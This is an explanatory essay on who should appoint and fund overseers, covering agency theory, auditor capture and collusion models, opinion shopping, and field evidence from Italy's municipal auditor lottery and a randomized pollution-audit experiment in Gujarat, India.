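# Who Should Appoint and Fund Overseers: The Design of Independent Oversight

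## Principals, agents and overseers

Independent oversight means checking people who hold power or spend other people's money, without answering to them. Auditors, ombudsmen (officials who look into citizens' complaints against public bodies), inspectorates, and the courts that review official decisions all do this work. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, treats them all as parts of one system of external control in its *Public Integrity Handbook*. *Independent Oversight Institutions* (Murphy and De Vrieze, 2020) traces public auditing back more than four thousand years, to Babylon, and notes that Aristotle wanted someone other than the spender to examine the state's accounts.

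An overseer depends on others for its appointment, its income and its access to the books. If the party being examined provides these, the overseer has a reason to find few problems. The difficulty is much the same whether that party is a town hall, a bank or a company that builds AI systems.

### A town, its mayor and its auditor

In thousands of Italian towns, citizens pay taxes, a mayor spends them, and an auditor checks the mayor's books. Mayors chose their own auditors until a 2011 reform replaced that choice with a lottery. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) studies what happened in these towns after the reform.

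The citizens are the principal, the party for whom someone else does a task. The mayor is the agent, who does the task and knows more about it than the citizens do. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, defined the relationship in similar terms and counted the state and the governed among the examples, next to employer and employee. (The word "agent" is older here than the "AI agent", a piece of software that carries out tasks on its own.)

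An agency problem arises between citizens and their mayor only when the mayor's interests differ from theirs and they cannot see everything the mayor does. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided what citizens cannot see into hidden action and hidden information.

Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe. Chasing unpaid property tax is tedious and makes enemies, and the citizens cannot tell how hard the mayor tries. They see only the results, which also depend on luck. Ross wrote the result as w(a, θ), where a is the agent's act and θ is the state of the world, everything the agent does not control. If the agent's pay could depend directly on a, the principal could pay only for the right act, and most of the problem would disappear. But the principal can usually observe only w.

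Citizens may learn little from w, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a careful mayor's building projects run over budget two times in ten, and a careless mayor's five times in ten. Citizens who initially think the two kinds of mayor equally likely, and then see one overrun, should put the chance of carelessness at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 per cent. That is enough to suspect the mayor but a poor basis for removing him or her from office. Half of the careless mayor's projects come in on budget and raise no suspicion.

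Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal does not. Citizens may see what the mayor does and still be unable to judge it. For example, they see the mayor close a bridge for repairs, but only the mayor has read the engineer's report. Arrow's example is the planned economy, where factories know what they could produce but have a reason to keep quiet about it, since a better-informed planner would set harder targets. A mayor who says the town cannot collect more tax may also be hiding what it could collect.

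CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures* also treats conduct as hidden action when people know about it but cannot prove it, because no court could enforce a contract that depended on it. For example, many residents may know that the mayor's cousin gets the town's paving contracts. Auditors are useful partly because they can turn such knowledge into a document that a council or court can act on.

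### The auditor is an agent too

The citizens could, in principle, check the books themselves. According to *Agency theory and the role of audit* (2005), a paper from the English chartered accountants' institute, ICAEW, shareholders in the mid-nineteenth century often audited their own companies, and nobody worried about whether they were independent of the managers. But most citizens lack the skill, and each would spend an evening on the accounts for a tiny share of the benefit. So they rely on an overseer, a person, body or system that checks the agent and reports to the principal, which makes the mayor the overseen party as well as the agent.

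This helps only if the auditor acts for the citizens, who know hardly more about the auditor than they did about the mayor. They cannot see how closely the auditor read the invoices, or what the auditor found and left out. A clean report looks the same whether the books were sound or the auditor stopped reading. ICAEW describes hiring an expert auditor as a further agency relationship, which raises the question of who audits the auditor. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) presents a formal model of the three levels, in which the party in the middle can cover for the one below.

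Some auditors will do the job properly simply because they are trustworthy. ICAEW rightly complains that the simplest version of the theory treats every agent as untrustworthy, which is false of many people. Arrow makes a related point about the professions, where much of the enforcement comes from ethics learnt in training and the desire for colleagues' good opinion, while economic models mostly cover financial incentives.

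How well reputation protects an auditor's independence depends on who hires the auditor. ICAEW argues that auditors have an incentive to guard their independence because a good reputation wins them work. This holds when the people hiring want a strict auditor, but when mayors do the hiring, a reputation for strictness could easily lose an auditor work in the next town.

An auditor can also fail the citizens without serving the mayor. For example, an auditor who fears a lawsuit may narrow the scope of the audit and fill the report with caveats, so the citizens learn less. Two other kinds of failure, collusion and capture, do serve the mayor. In collusion, an overseer agrees, openly or tacitly, to hide a finding in return for a benefit. In capture, an overseer serves the interests of the overseen party instead of the principal's, even without such an agreement. Italian municipal auditors serve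 three-year terms, during which they both advise the mayor on the budget and check it. Vannutelli regards this long working relationship as a serious risk of capture in itself.

One response is to add another overseer above the first. In Italy, municipal auditors send their reports and a long questionnaire to the National Court of Auditors, which can start proceedings against a town. But the Court works largely from what the auditors send, so it has much less to go on if they don't report problems.

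### Four means of control

Suppose the mayor would like a quiet auditor and has no wish to break the law. There are four main ways to get one.

- Choosing the overseer: before the reform, Italian town councils elected the auditor by majority vote, and since the mayor always had the majority, the mayor in effect made the choice.
- Renewing or dismissing the overseer: an Italian auditor could serve a second three-year term, and Vannutelli observes that this gave the mayor a clear means of retaliation against an awkward one.
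- Paying the overseer: only 41 per cent of supreme audit institutions, the national bodies that audit governments, reported full freedom from interference in managing their budgets between 2020 and 2022, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Scanning Supreme Audit Institutions Independence*.
- Deciding what the overseer sees: in the same survey, 46 per cent reported full freedom from interference in getting documents and information on time.

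A law may restrict one of these means and leave another open. Even before 2011, Italy restricted two of them fairly well. National rules set a minimum and maximum for the auditor's pay according to the size of the town, which left the mayor little room to reward or punish. The council could dismiss an auditor mid-term only by proving a failure to act or a breach of duty. But the mayor still controlled selection and renewal, so an auditor who was secure for the three-year term still had to consider whether the mayor would renew the appointment.

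The survey of national audit bodies supports the same conclusion. INTOSAI Journal reports that most of them could carry out their formal audit work without serious obstruction, and that the interference involved budgets, documents and internal administration. A government can keep an auditor short of staff without ever ordering it to drop a finding. The survey results are self-reported, and an audit body under real pressure may not want to admit it.

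Friendship, the hope of a later job and the prospect of other work can also influence overseers. The Italian auditors, for example, are mostly self-employed accountants who also work for local people and small businesses, and a municipal post makes them more visible and may bring them new clients. These influences are harder to regulate by law than appointment, tenure, pay and access, which is one reason statutes concentrate on those four.

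### Independent of whom?

A rule can transfer the four means of control to other parties, but it cannot eliminate them all. Murphy and De Vrieze reject the idea that an oversight body should be "absolutely" independent, because someone (the appointing body) has to choose its members and someone has to fund it. A claim that an overseer is independent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies from whom.

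The first party an overseer might need to be independent of is the one it oversees. If a mayor did not choose the auditor, cannot remove them and does not pay them, the auditor is independent of the mayor, at least as far as rules can make them so.

An auditor who is independent of the body being audited may still depend on the government of the day. If a national minister picks the auditors for every town, for example, control of the auditors passes from the mayors to the minister, and the auditors may go easy on towns that the minister's party runs and hard on the rest. When the overseen party is the national government itself, as it is for a supreme audit institution, independence from the overseen party and independence from the government are the same thing.

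An overseer may also need independence from industry. In the town, an auditor who does the private accounts of builders who depend on municipal contracts could be free of both mayor and minister and still prefer not to look at the paving bills. For a body that regulates banks or telephone companies, the industry is the overseen party and at least as great a danger as politicians.

Independence from politicians can conflict with independence from the regulated firms. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, describe a widely used index that scores regulators on their legal independence from politicians. A regulator can score higher if it is funded by fees from the firms it regulates instead of a government grant. This makes sense as a measure of independence from ministers, but not of independence from the firms. To explain an unexpected result, Maggetti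 has suggested that relying on the industry may help a regulator resist politicians.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is written into the rules, through provisions such as a long fixed term, narrow grounds for dismissal, no possibility of reappointment, and a budget the overseen party can't control. Actual independence is shown in conduct. Hanretty and Koop (2012) draw this distinction for regulators and politicians in *Shall the law set them free?*, using the example of Abel Mateus, chairman of Portugal's competition authority. Mateus quarrelled with ministers over aggressive measures against former state-owned utilities, and the government did not reappoint him. Letting a term run out need not break any rule, and a successor can infer that challenging ministers risks the same outcome.

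A regulator can also be freer in practice than its statute suggests. Drafters of laws in Commonwealth countries often give ministers sweeping powers that nobody expects them to use except in an emergency.

Gilardi and Maggetti compare the formal independence of 16 European regulators with their actual independence from politicians. They find a weak positive link that is not statistically significant, with the formal score accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator looked freer in practice than on paper, and Sweden's looked less free. Sixteen cases cannot settle much, though. The estimated slope is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one.

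Hanretty and Koop used a larger dataset, covering the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in Western Europe. They measured political dependence by how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of government and how quickly chief executives turned over in general. On this measure, formal independence did matter, as did the rule of law and the number of "veto players", the actors whose agreement a government needs before it can act. The measure is crude, since a long-serving chief executive may be independent or merely obedient, but Hanretty and Koop examined the 26 who had lasted twelve years or more and found little sign of obedience. Neither comparison covers independence from the regulated firms.

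The larger study deserves more weight, and its evidence suggests that the rules are worth writing but are not enough on their own. Experience with national auditors is consistent with this. In *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), the OECD and the INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports national auditors, report that the law often guarantees auditors' independence but practice is uneven, and that independence has declined for the third survey cycle in a row.

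Statutes can also be patchy on appointment, which matters most for the town. A law may protect the auditor very well from the first day in office and still let the mayor choose the auditor. When Hanretty and Koop tested which legal provisions belong together as signs of formal independence, they had to drop the method of appointing the agency's head and board, because such items were either unrelated to the rest or impossible to rank sensibly.

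## Why an overseer chosen by the overseen reports too little

Whoever appoints an auditor usually also decides whether to reappoint them. If the audited party makes that decision, an auditor who reports a fault risks losing a client, and that loss can easily exceed any penalty for keeping quiet.

### What a bad report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a client's accounts. If the auditor hides it, there is a chance q that the concealment comes to light, and the auditor then suffers a penalty L (fines, damages, a suspended licence). If the auditor reports it, the chance of losing the client goes up by s. R is the value today of all future profit from that client. An auditor who cares only about money reports the fault only if

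q·L > s·R

In words, the expected cost of hiding the fault has to be larger than the expected cost of reporting it.

Say the client brings in a profit of 20 a year indefinitely, and the auditor applies a discount factor of 0.9, which means treating next year's 20 as worth 18 today, the following year's as worth 16.2, and so on. Then

R = 20 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 20 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 180

If a bad report is certain to lose the client (s = 1) and one concealment in five comes to light (q = 0.2), L must exceed 180 / 0.2 = 900, or 45 years' profit from the client. A fine of ten years' profit would look harsh but fall far short of that amount.

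R includes only profit that the auditor could not easily replace. An auditor who can readily find equally good clients loses little when one leaves. But a client's first audit costs more than later ones, because the auditor has to learn how the business works, so an established client is worth more than a new one. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, based a theory of independence on this surplus, which a client can threaten to take away.

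Lawmakers can change any of the four terms. Heavier fines raise L, inspections of auditors' files raise q, and a limit on reappointment cuts R. On the same figures, an Italian municipal auditor who is near the end of a first three-year term and can be reappointed once would have an R of about 49, so any penalty above 244 would favour reporting. If the client has no say in whether the auditor stays, s is zero, and any real chance of a penalty favours reporting.

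The formula leaves out conscience. With a fine of 200, hiding the fault costs the auditor 40 on average and reporting it costs 180, so the auditor would report it only if avoiding the lie were worth more than 140 to them. For some auditors it easily would be, but the principal can't tell which ones. The formula also assumes the auditor has already found the fault, but an auditor who would rather not face the choice can avoid it by reading fewer invoices.

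### Shopping for an opinion

A client who may choose has an advantage even if no auditor ever thinks about money. Auditors differ in how they read the rules and how much doubt they tolerate. Suppose each of them would pass a particular faulty client with probability 0.2. If someone else assigns an auditor at random, the client gets a clean report 20 per cent of the time. If the client can sound out five auditors first, the chance that at least one of them is lenient is

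1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

With ten auditors, the figure is 89 per cent. Choosing an auditor because they are likely to give a favourable report is called opinion shopping.

Opinion shopping makes a clean report less informative to the principal. Suppose one client in ten is faulty and auditors always pass the rest. Under random assignment, about 2 per cent of clients with clean reports are faulty. If every faulty client can consult five auditors before choosing one, the figure rises to about 7 per cent. Without an audit it would be 10 per cent, so shopping removes more than half of the reduction in risk that an audit provides under random assignment.

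Nobody in this example lies, so heavier penalties for concealment would do little. A client that doesn't ask in advance but changes auditor after every bad report has the same 67 per cent chance of finding a lenient one within five attempts, though this takes longer and investors may notice.

The 67 per cent depends on the auditors judging independently of one another. If they all had the same training and agreed on every case, five opinions would be no better for the client than one, and the figure would stay at 20 per cent. Real auditors are presumably somewhere in between, closer to agreement where the rules are precise. But competition may raise the 0.2 itself over the years, because clients leave strict auditors for lenient ones.

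Which reform would help depends on whether auditors report too little because they fear losing the client or because clients shop for a lenient one. A lottery stops the shopping, but the fear remains if the client can still dismiss the auditor. A single fixed term removes that fear but lets the client shop at the start. Field evidence, including the results of Italy's lottery, gives some idea of how large these effects are.

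### Paying for silence

A client can also offer the auditor something in return for silence. Tirole's three-level model shows how much it costs to prevent this. His 1992 version is the easiest to follow, and *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga 1999) summarizes it briefly.

Suppose a town wants to pave a road that is worth 200 to it. The work costs the paving firm either 60 or 100, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. Without an inspector, the town's best offer is 100, because an offer of 60 would leave it with no road half the time. A low-cost firm then makes a profit of 40.

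Now the town hires an inspector. When the cost is low, the inspector finds proof of it half the time, and when the cost is high there is nothing to find. Proof lets the town pay 60 instead of 100, so a low-cost firm would give up to 40 to suppress it. But a bribe is usually worth less to the inspector than the firm spends on it, because it may have to be a favour that the inspector would not have paid full price for, and because both sides run a legal risk. If the inspector values the bribe at half of what the firm spends, the largest bribe is worth 20 to the inspector, so the town must pay a reward of at least 20 for proof.

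In general the reward must be at least k times the agent's stake in silence, where k is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the overseer. The town's average saving per road is

P × (1 − k) × D

where P is the chance that the inspector finds proof and D is the difference between the two costs. In the example this comes to 0.25 × 0.5 × 40 = 5. An incorruptible inspector, who needs no reward, would save the town 10. If bribes passed without any loss (k = 1), the town would hand the inspector everything it recovered, and the inspector would be useless to it.

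Tirole's 1986 version of the model has no factor k, so the overseer receives the full value of any bribe. The difficulty there comes from risk. If the overseer is rewarded only when proof turns up, their income depends on luck, and a cautious overseer wants compensation for that.

In the paving example, the inspector can hide proof but cannot invent it. Many findings have weaker support, and an inspector who had only an opinion could claim the reward on every road. Baliga's solution is to ask the firm and the inspector separately. If both report a low cost, the firm gets 60 and the inspector gets 20. If both report no evidence, the firm gets 100 and the inspector gets nothing. If their answers differ, the town pays neither. The firm would have to spend its whole gain of 40 to buy the inspector's agreement, so it has no reason to try, and the town pays no more than it would with solid proof.

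Baliga's scheme is cheap but looks fragile. An inspector who expects the firm to deny everything earns nothing by contradicting it, so both could end up staying silent even without a bribe.

Rewards for findings can also lead an overseer to extort money from innocent parties by threatening false reports. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) conclude that a principal may do well to tolerate some bribery, since it is at least the guilty who pay, but should never tolerate extortion, which punishes good behaviour. They mainly recommend making evidence verifiable. A dated photograph of the road, for example, protects both the town and an honest firm.

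The firm may also pay the inspector not to inspect at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it only when inspecting takes little effort and is likely to produce information. The paving inspector has a one-in-four chance of earning 20, so an inspection is worth 5 on average. If the inspector values the time and trouble of each inspection at 4, agreeing not to inspect means giving up only 1.

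### Capture without envelopes

Firms usually influence officials by means other than cash bribes. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) lists friendship, the hope of a later job, silence about the agency's mistakes, and pressure through politicians whom the industry has helped to elect. It quotes a former US assistant secretary of defence on how officers who manage contracts with the arms industry may damage their prospects of a second career after retirement if they are too strict with contractors.

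Their model has a monopoly that knows its own technology, an agency that may discover it, and a Congress that relies on the agency's report. A favour worth 1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ, where λ is the extra cost from waste and risk. The k in the paving example is therefore 1 / (1 + λ). If a favour costs the firm twice what it is worth to the official, k is one half.

Congress can pay the agency k times the firm's stake, and Laffont and Tirole show that it does better if it also makes the stake smaller. A fixed price high enough for an inefficient firm leaves an efficient one with a large profit, and so with a lot to lose if the agency reports that it is efficient. If Congress instead reimburses more of the firm's actual costs, an efficient firm has less to lose, but an inefficient one has less reason to economise, so costs rise and output falls. The public bears these losses even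 if no official ever accepts a favour, so an absence of scandals is weak evidence that capture does no harm. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, with the rules that exist to prevent it as the larger part below the water.

In the model, the only favour the agency can offer is to withhold information from Congress, so only groups that gain from Congress's ignorance have a reason to reward it. Consumers want high output and low prices, which require Congress to know the firm's true costs, so they have no influence however well they organise. Local residents who suffer from the firm's pollution do have influence, because an uninformed Congress sets output lower. Once they organise, Congress has to reduce what they, as well as the firm, gain from its ignorance, and the changes it makes leave the firm with a higher profit. Opposing lobbies may therefore add to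 the damage rather than cancel each other out.

This last result holds only if Congress cannot shut the firm down. Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress itself serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification.

### Inside and outside auditors

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, apply similar reasoning to companies. In their model, shareholders can check a manager with two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and never collude. The best contract may use internal auditors routinely and external ones at random.

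The paving example illustrates why random checks help. Suppose an outside inspector re-examines one road in four and always discovers the true cost. A low-cost firm that has bought the town inspector's silence then keeps its 40 only three times in four, so silence is worth 30 to it instead of 40. The reward the town must offer its own inspector drops from 20 to 15. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on what the outside inspector charges.

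Kofman and Lawarree also find that the harshest possible punishment for the manager is not the best policy. A manager with more to lose will offer a larger bribe, which makes the overseer harder to keep honest. If proof of a low cost also led to a ban that cost the paving firm another 40 and brought the town nothing, the inspector's silence would be worth 80 to the firm. The town would then have to pay the inspector a reward of 40, which is all it recovers from the firm. The ban might still be worthwhile if it scared some firms into honesty.

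In their model, Kofman and Lawarree assume that external auditors never collude. That assumption is doubtful when the overseen party hires the auditor. An outside accounting firm that the manager picks, pays and can replace is external in the ordinary sense, but its incentives are closer to those of the model's internal auditor.

Khalil and Lawarree (2006) conclude that if collusion is easy enough, an auditor may be worth nothing to a principal who cannot commit in advance to carrying out audits. In their model, this is true even when sanctions for fraud are very stiff. They take this as a reason to want an independent external auditor.

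Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, gives a reason for principals not to do the checking themselves, even when they are just as good at it. In this model, whoever monitors sees the result privately, and nobody can promise in advance to monitor. An employer who has promised a bonus for good work, and who alone sees the work, is tempted to say it was bad. An employer who expects good work is also tempted not to check. A separate overseer does not pay the bonus and so lacks the first temptation, and the employer can pay the overseer in a way that makes checking worthwhile. Strausz finds that the possibility of collusion reduces these advantages but does not eliminate them. An overseer can therefore be useful without being incorruptible, though Khalil and Lawarree's result suggests that this has limits.

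### Bias without corrupt intent

All of these models describe an overseer who knows about a fault and decides whether to report it. In 2002, after a run of American accounting scandals, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that most bad audits instead result from unconscious bias. People, including accountants, accept evidence for the conclusion they would like to reach and discount evidence against it, mostly without noticing. Congress had just passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened control of the accounting industry and added criminal penalties for fraud, but the three researchers thought it addressed the wrong problem.

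*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an older article in MIT Sloan Management Review, traces auditors' bias to the fact that the organisations they audit hire, pay and sometimes fire them. It does not accuse auditors of corruption either.

Small distortions can add up. In a made-up example, an auditor starts with a one-in-ten suspicion that a client's accounts are false, then finds five odd transactions. To a neutral reader, each transaction is twice as likely if the accounts are false as if they are sound, so the five together raise the odds of falsehood from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78 per cent. An auditor who would like the client to be honest finds each transaction a bit easier to explain, and treats it as only 1.4 times as likely. None of the five readings would look unreasonable to a colleague, but together they lead this auditor to put the probability at 37 per cent.

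Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010) ran experiments to test whether people with a conflict of interest believe their own slanted judgments. They compared participants' public statements with their private judgments, which participants had a clear incentive to make objective. Someone who exaggerates on purpose should drop the exaggeration in private, but the participants largely did not. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both kinds of judgment, and the two were consistent, so Moore and colleagues concluded that people believed their biased assessments.

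Audit firms have written standards and colleagues who review the work, which may catch some of the bias seen in experiments. But real auditors also spend years with a client and have far more money at stake than people in an experiment. Some bias of this kind probably survives in practice, but we can't tell from the experiments how much it matters compared with plain fear of losing the client.

If bias is a large part of the problem, several popular remedies look weaker. A higher L deters an auditor who knows of a fault from hiding it, but has much less effect on one who sincerely sees none. It could encourage more careful checking, but according to the 2002 article, people cannot correct for their biases even when they try. The article also suggests that disclosure would help little. As the accounting professor James Martin summarises it, investors do not know how far to discount the opinion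 of an auditor who admits a conflict of interest, and the admission may even increase the auditor's bias. Stricter accounting standards help only to a degree, because even a little ambiguity leaves room for bias. The remaining option is to change the relationship itself, so that the auditor has no reason to want the client to be sound.

### When reputation is enough

One counterargument, from ICAEW, is that auditors need a good reputation to win work. In DeAngelo's more precise version, an auditor who helps one client cheat risks losing the others if the truth comes out, so the surplus from those other clients acts as a bond for good behaviour.

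This fits easily into the earlier formula. Suppose the auditor has n other clients, each worth R, and a fraction f of them would leave after a scandal. The penalty L is then f·n·R, and the condition for reporting the fault becomes

q·f·n > s

R cancels out. With q = 0.2 and s = 1 as before, an auditor with more than five other clients will report if all of them would leave after a scandal. If only a third would leave, the auditor needs more than fifteen. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, but this requires clients of similar size. To report on a client worth ten times as much as each of the others, the auditor needs more than fifty others, even if all of them would leave.

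A disgraced auditor may not lose its clients. A company that wants to borrow or sell shares has good reason to drop one, because it needs outsiders to believe its accounts. A mayor has much less reason to do so, since taxpayers can't easily take their money elsewhere.

The risk of losing other clients restrains an accounting firm much more than it restrains a partner whose income and standing come mainly from one big account. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, even though it had a great many other clients to lose, and it lost them within months of the collapse.

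Evidence from audit fees gives the reputation argument some support. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For* (2018) distinguishes auditors who charge all their clients more than expected from fees that are unusually high for a single engagement. Auditors who charge everyone more tend to deliver better audits, but a high fee on a single engagement has no such link with quality. Some clients therefore seem willing to pay for a stricter auditor. However, these may well be the companies with the least to hide, in which case we could infer little from them about how other companies behave.

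Reputation is therefore a reasonable safeguard where bad audits come to light fairly often, clients depend on the confidence of lenders or investors, and the people who sign the report share in the loss. Many public bodies do not depend on that confidence.

### Who knows the good auditors?

The other serious reply is that an outsider or a lottery may choose someone who lacks the skill to find the fault. A bank knows which auditors understand derivatives, and a town with a troubled water company knows who has dealt with one before.

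The fee evidence gives this objection some weight. Membership of one of the biggest firms, office size and industry specialisation do not fully explain the quality differences in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For*. Clients therefore appear to recognise something about good auditors that credentials would miss.

A fault reaches the principal only if the auditor both finds and reports it. Suppose an auditor chosen by the client would find 90 per cent of faults and report half of those, while an auditor drawn by lot would find 60 per cent and report 95 per cent of those. The chosen auditor would then report 45 per cent of all faults, and the drawn one 57 per cent. To do better, the chosen auditor would have to report more than 63 per cent of the faults found. But a client who knows the auditors well enough to pick the most skilful can probably also pick the most accommodating.

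Letting the overseen party choose its overseer is fairly safe when that party wants to know the truth. A mayor who suspects a clerk of stealing parking fees will look for the best auditor available, so nobody else needs to intervene. But the same mayor is a poor judge of who should examine the mayor's own contracts. For that job, the town can describe the skills required and let someone else choose among the auditors who have them. The competence objection is strongest when only two or three people have those skills, because there is then little choice.

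## Assigning overseers by lot

If a minister chose the auditor instead of the mayor, the auditor would have a reason to please the minister. A lottery among qualified people avoids this because the winner doesn't owe the job to anyone. The best field evidence on lotteries comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which tried one for auditors who measure factory pollution, and from Italy's municipal auditors.

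### How a draw works

Drawing a name is the easy part. Most of the design is in the steps around it.

1. Certify a pool. Italy lets any certified public accountant apply to join the list. Gujarat's environmental regulator recertifies its audit teams every two years.
2. Set a minimum level of competence. An Italian town with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants needs someone with two years as a certified accountant. From 5,000 inhabitants the minimum is five years and one earlier municipal appointment, and from 15,000 it is ten years and two appointments.
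3. Draw a name. An Italian town must notify the prefecture, the local office of the Interior Ministry, at least two months before its auditor's term ends. The prefecture then holds a computerised draw in public, which Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) describe in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*. It draws three names for each post, and the second and third are reserves.
4. Fix the fee in advance, at a level that covers the cost of doing the work properly. Otherwise the two sides can bargain over it after the draw.
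5. Bar the overseen party from refusing. An Italian council must appoint the first name unless that person declines or is ineligible, for example because they recently sat on the council or already hold eight such posts.
6. Check the work. A lottery does not make an auditor diligent, and the overseen party can still offer a bribe once it knows who won.

A small change to the fifth step can undo much of the benefit. Friuli Venezia Giulia, an Italian region that makes its own rules, adopted a draw in 2016 but lets municipalities choose among the names drawn. This brings back opinion shopping. If one auditor in five is lenient, a choice of three names raises the mayor's chance of finding a lenient one from 20 to 49 per cent. In Sicily the city council itself carries out the draw, and Vannutelli thinks this increases the risk of illicit acts.

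### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most hired and paid a private firm to do it. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

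Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit, and moved a random half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

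- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

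If each visit has a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, an auditor who cheats routinely will probably face one. Someone who invents figures at 15 visits has a 96 per cent chance of at least one recheck, assuming the chances are independent.

Near the end of the experiment the researchers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, and found that the auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, compared with 59 per cent in the rechecks. Some 73 per cent of the auditors' dust readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent in the rechecks. Auditors who made up a reading apparently chose one that was legal but not low enough to arouse suspicion.

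Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, but some continued. The auditors still reported 39 per cent of their dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the rechecks.

To test whether the new system simply attracted more honest firms, Duflo and colleagues compared how the same firms reported under each system. Some audit firms worked under both at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than when the plant had hired it. A more demanding comparison, which uses the gap between the auditor's reading and the recheck, points in the same direction, but the estimate within firms is imprecise (0.15 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10).

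In Gujarat, at least, much of the false reporting was probably deliberate rather than the result of unconscious bias. Bias may affect how an accountant interprets a doubtful transaction, but it can hardly explain why auditors reported readings that nobody took.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

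This pattern fits the way the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a plant expected the regulator to act on them.

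The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the fall to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had bad records and other high readings. Their estimate of about 1,300 dollars in costs and 7,300 dollars in benefits per plant is also tentative.

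### A package of four changes

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, and later added pay for accuracy, so we can't tell how much each contributed or what random assignment would have done alone.

Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, higher fees and rechecks depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no rechecks can pocket the extra money or pass it back to the plant. If there are rechecks but the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors known for leniency continue to win business. And an auditor who is chosen by lot but paid too little can't afford to take the measurements.

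Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. Taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, but the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher than the old price. An auditor who did not fear getting caught or losing future work would, on average, have lost money by switching to honest work.

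The team also tested the more obvious remedy of having the government inspect plants more often. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to the study's funder, gives preliminary results. Inspections roughly doubled, from two to four per plant each year, and plants received more citations for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, so some benefit is quite possible.

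### What Gujarat did afterwards

The Board's leadership approved a revised audit scheme in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the work. Since March 2015, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. The plants pay a fixed price. The details of assignment and payment come from *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the experimenters' research network.

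It is less clear what became of the rechecks. The new guidelines required them, according to J-PAL's announcement *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. But 3ie's summary of what the Board acted on, in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, mentions random allocation and the fixed fee but not rechecks. If rechecks are rare in practice, the 80 per cent improvement is a poor guide to the statewide scheme, because auditors in the experiment knew that someone might repeat their measurements. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of the statewide audits.

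India's environment ministry has since taken up the idea nationally in its Environment Audit Rules, issued on 29 August 2025, which provide for certified auditors and their random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* lists auditors' capacity and independence among the tests the rules still have to pass. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis on the blog Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could damage the auditors' credibility.

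### Italy's municipal lottery

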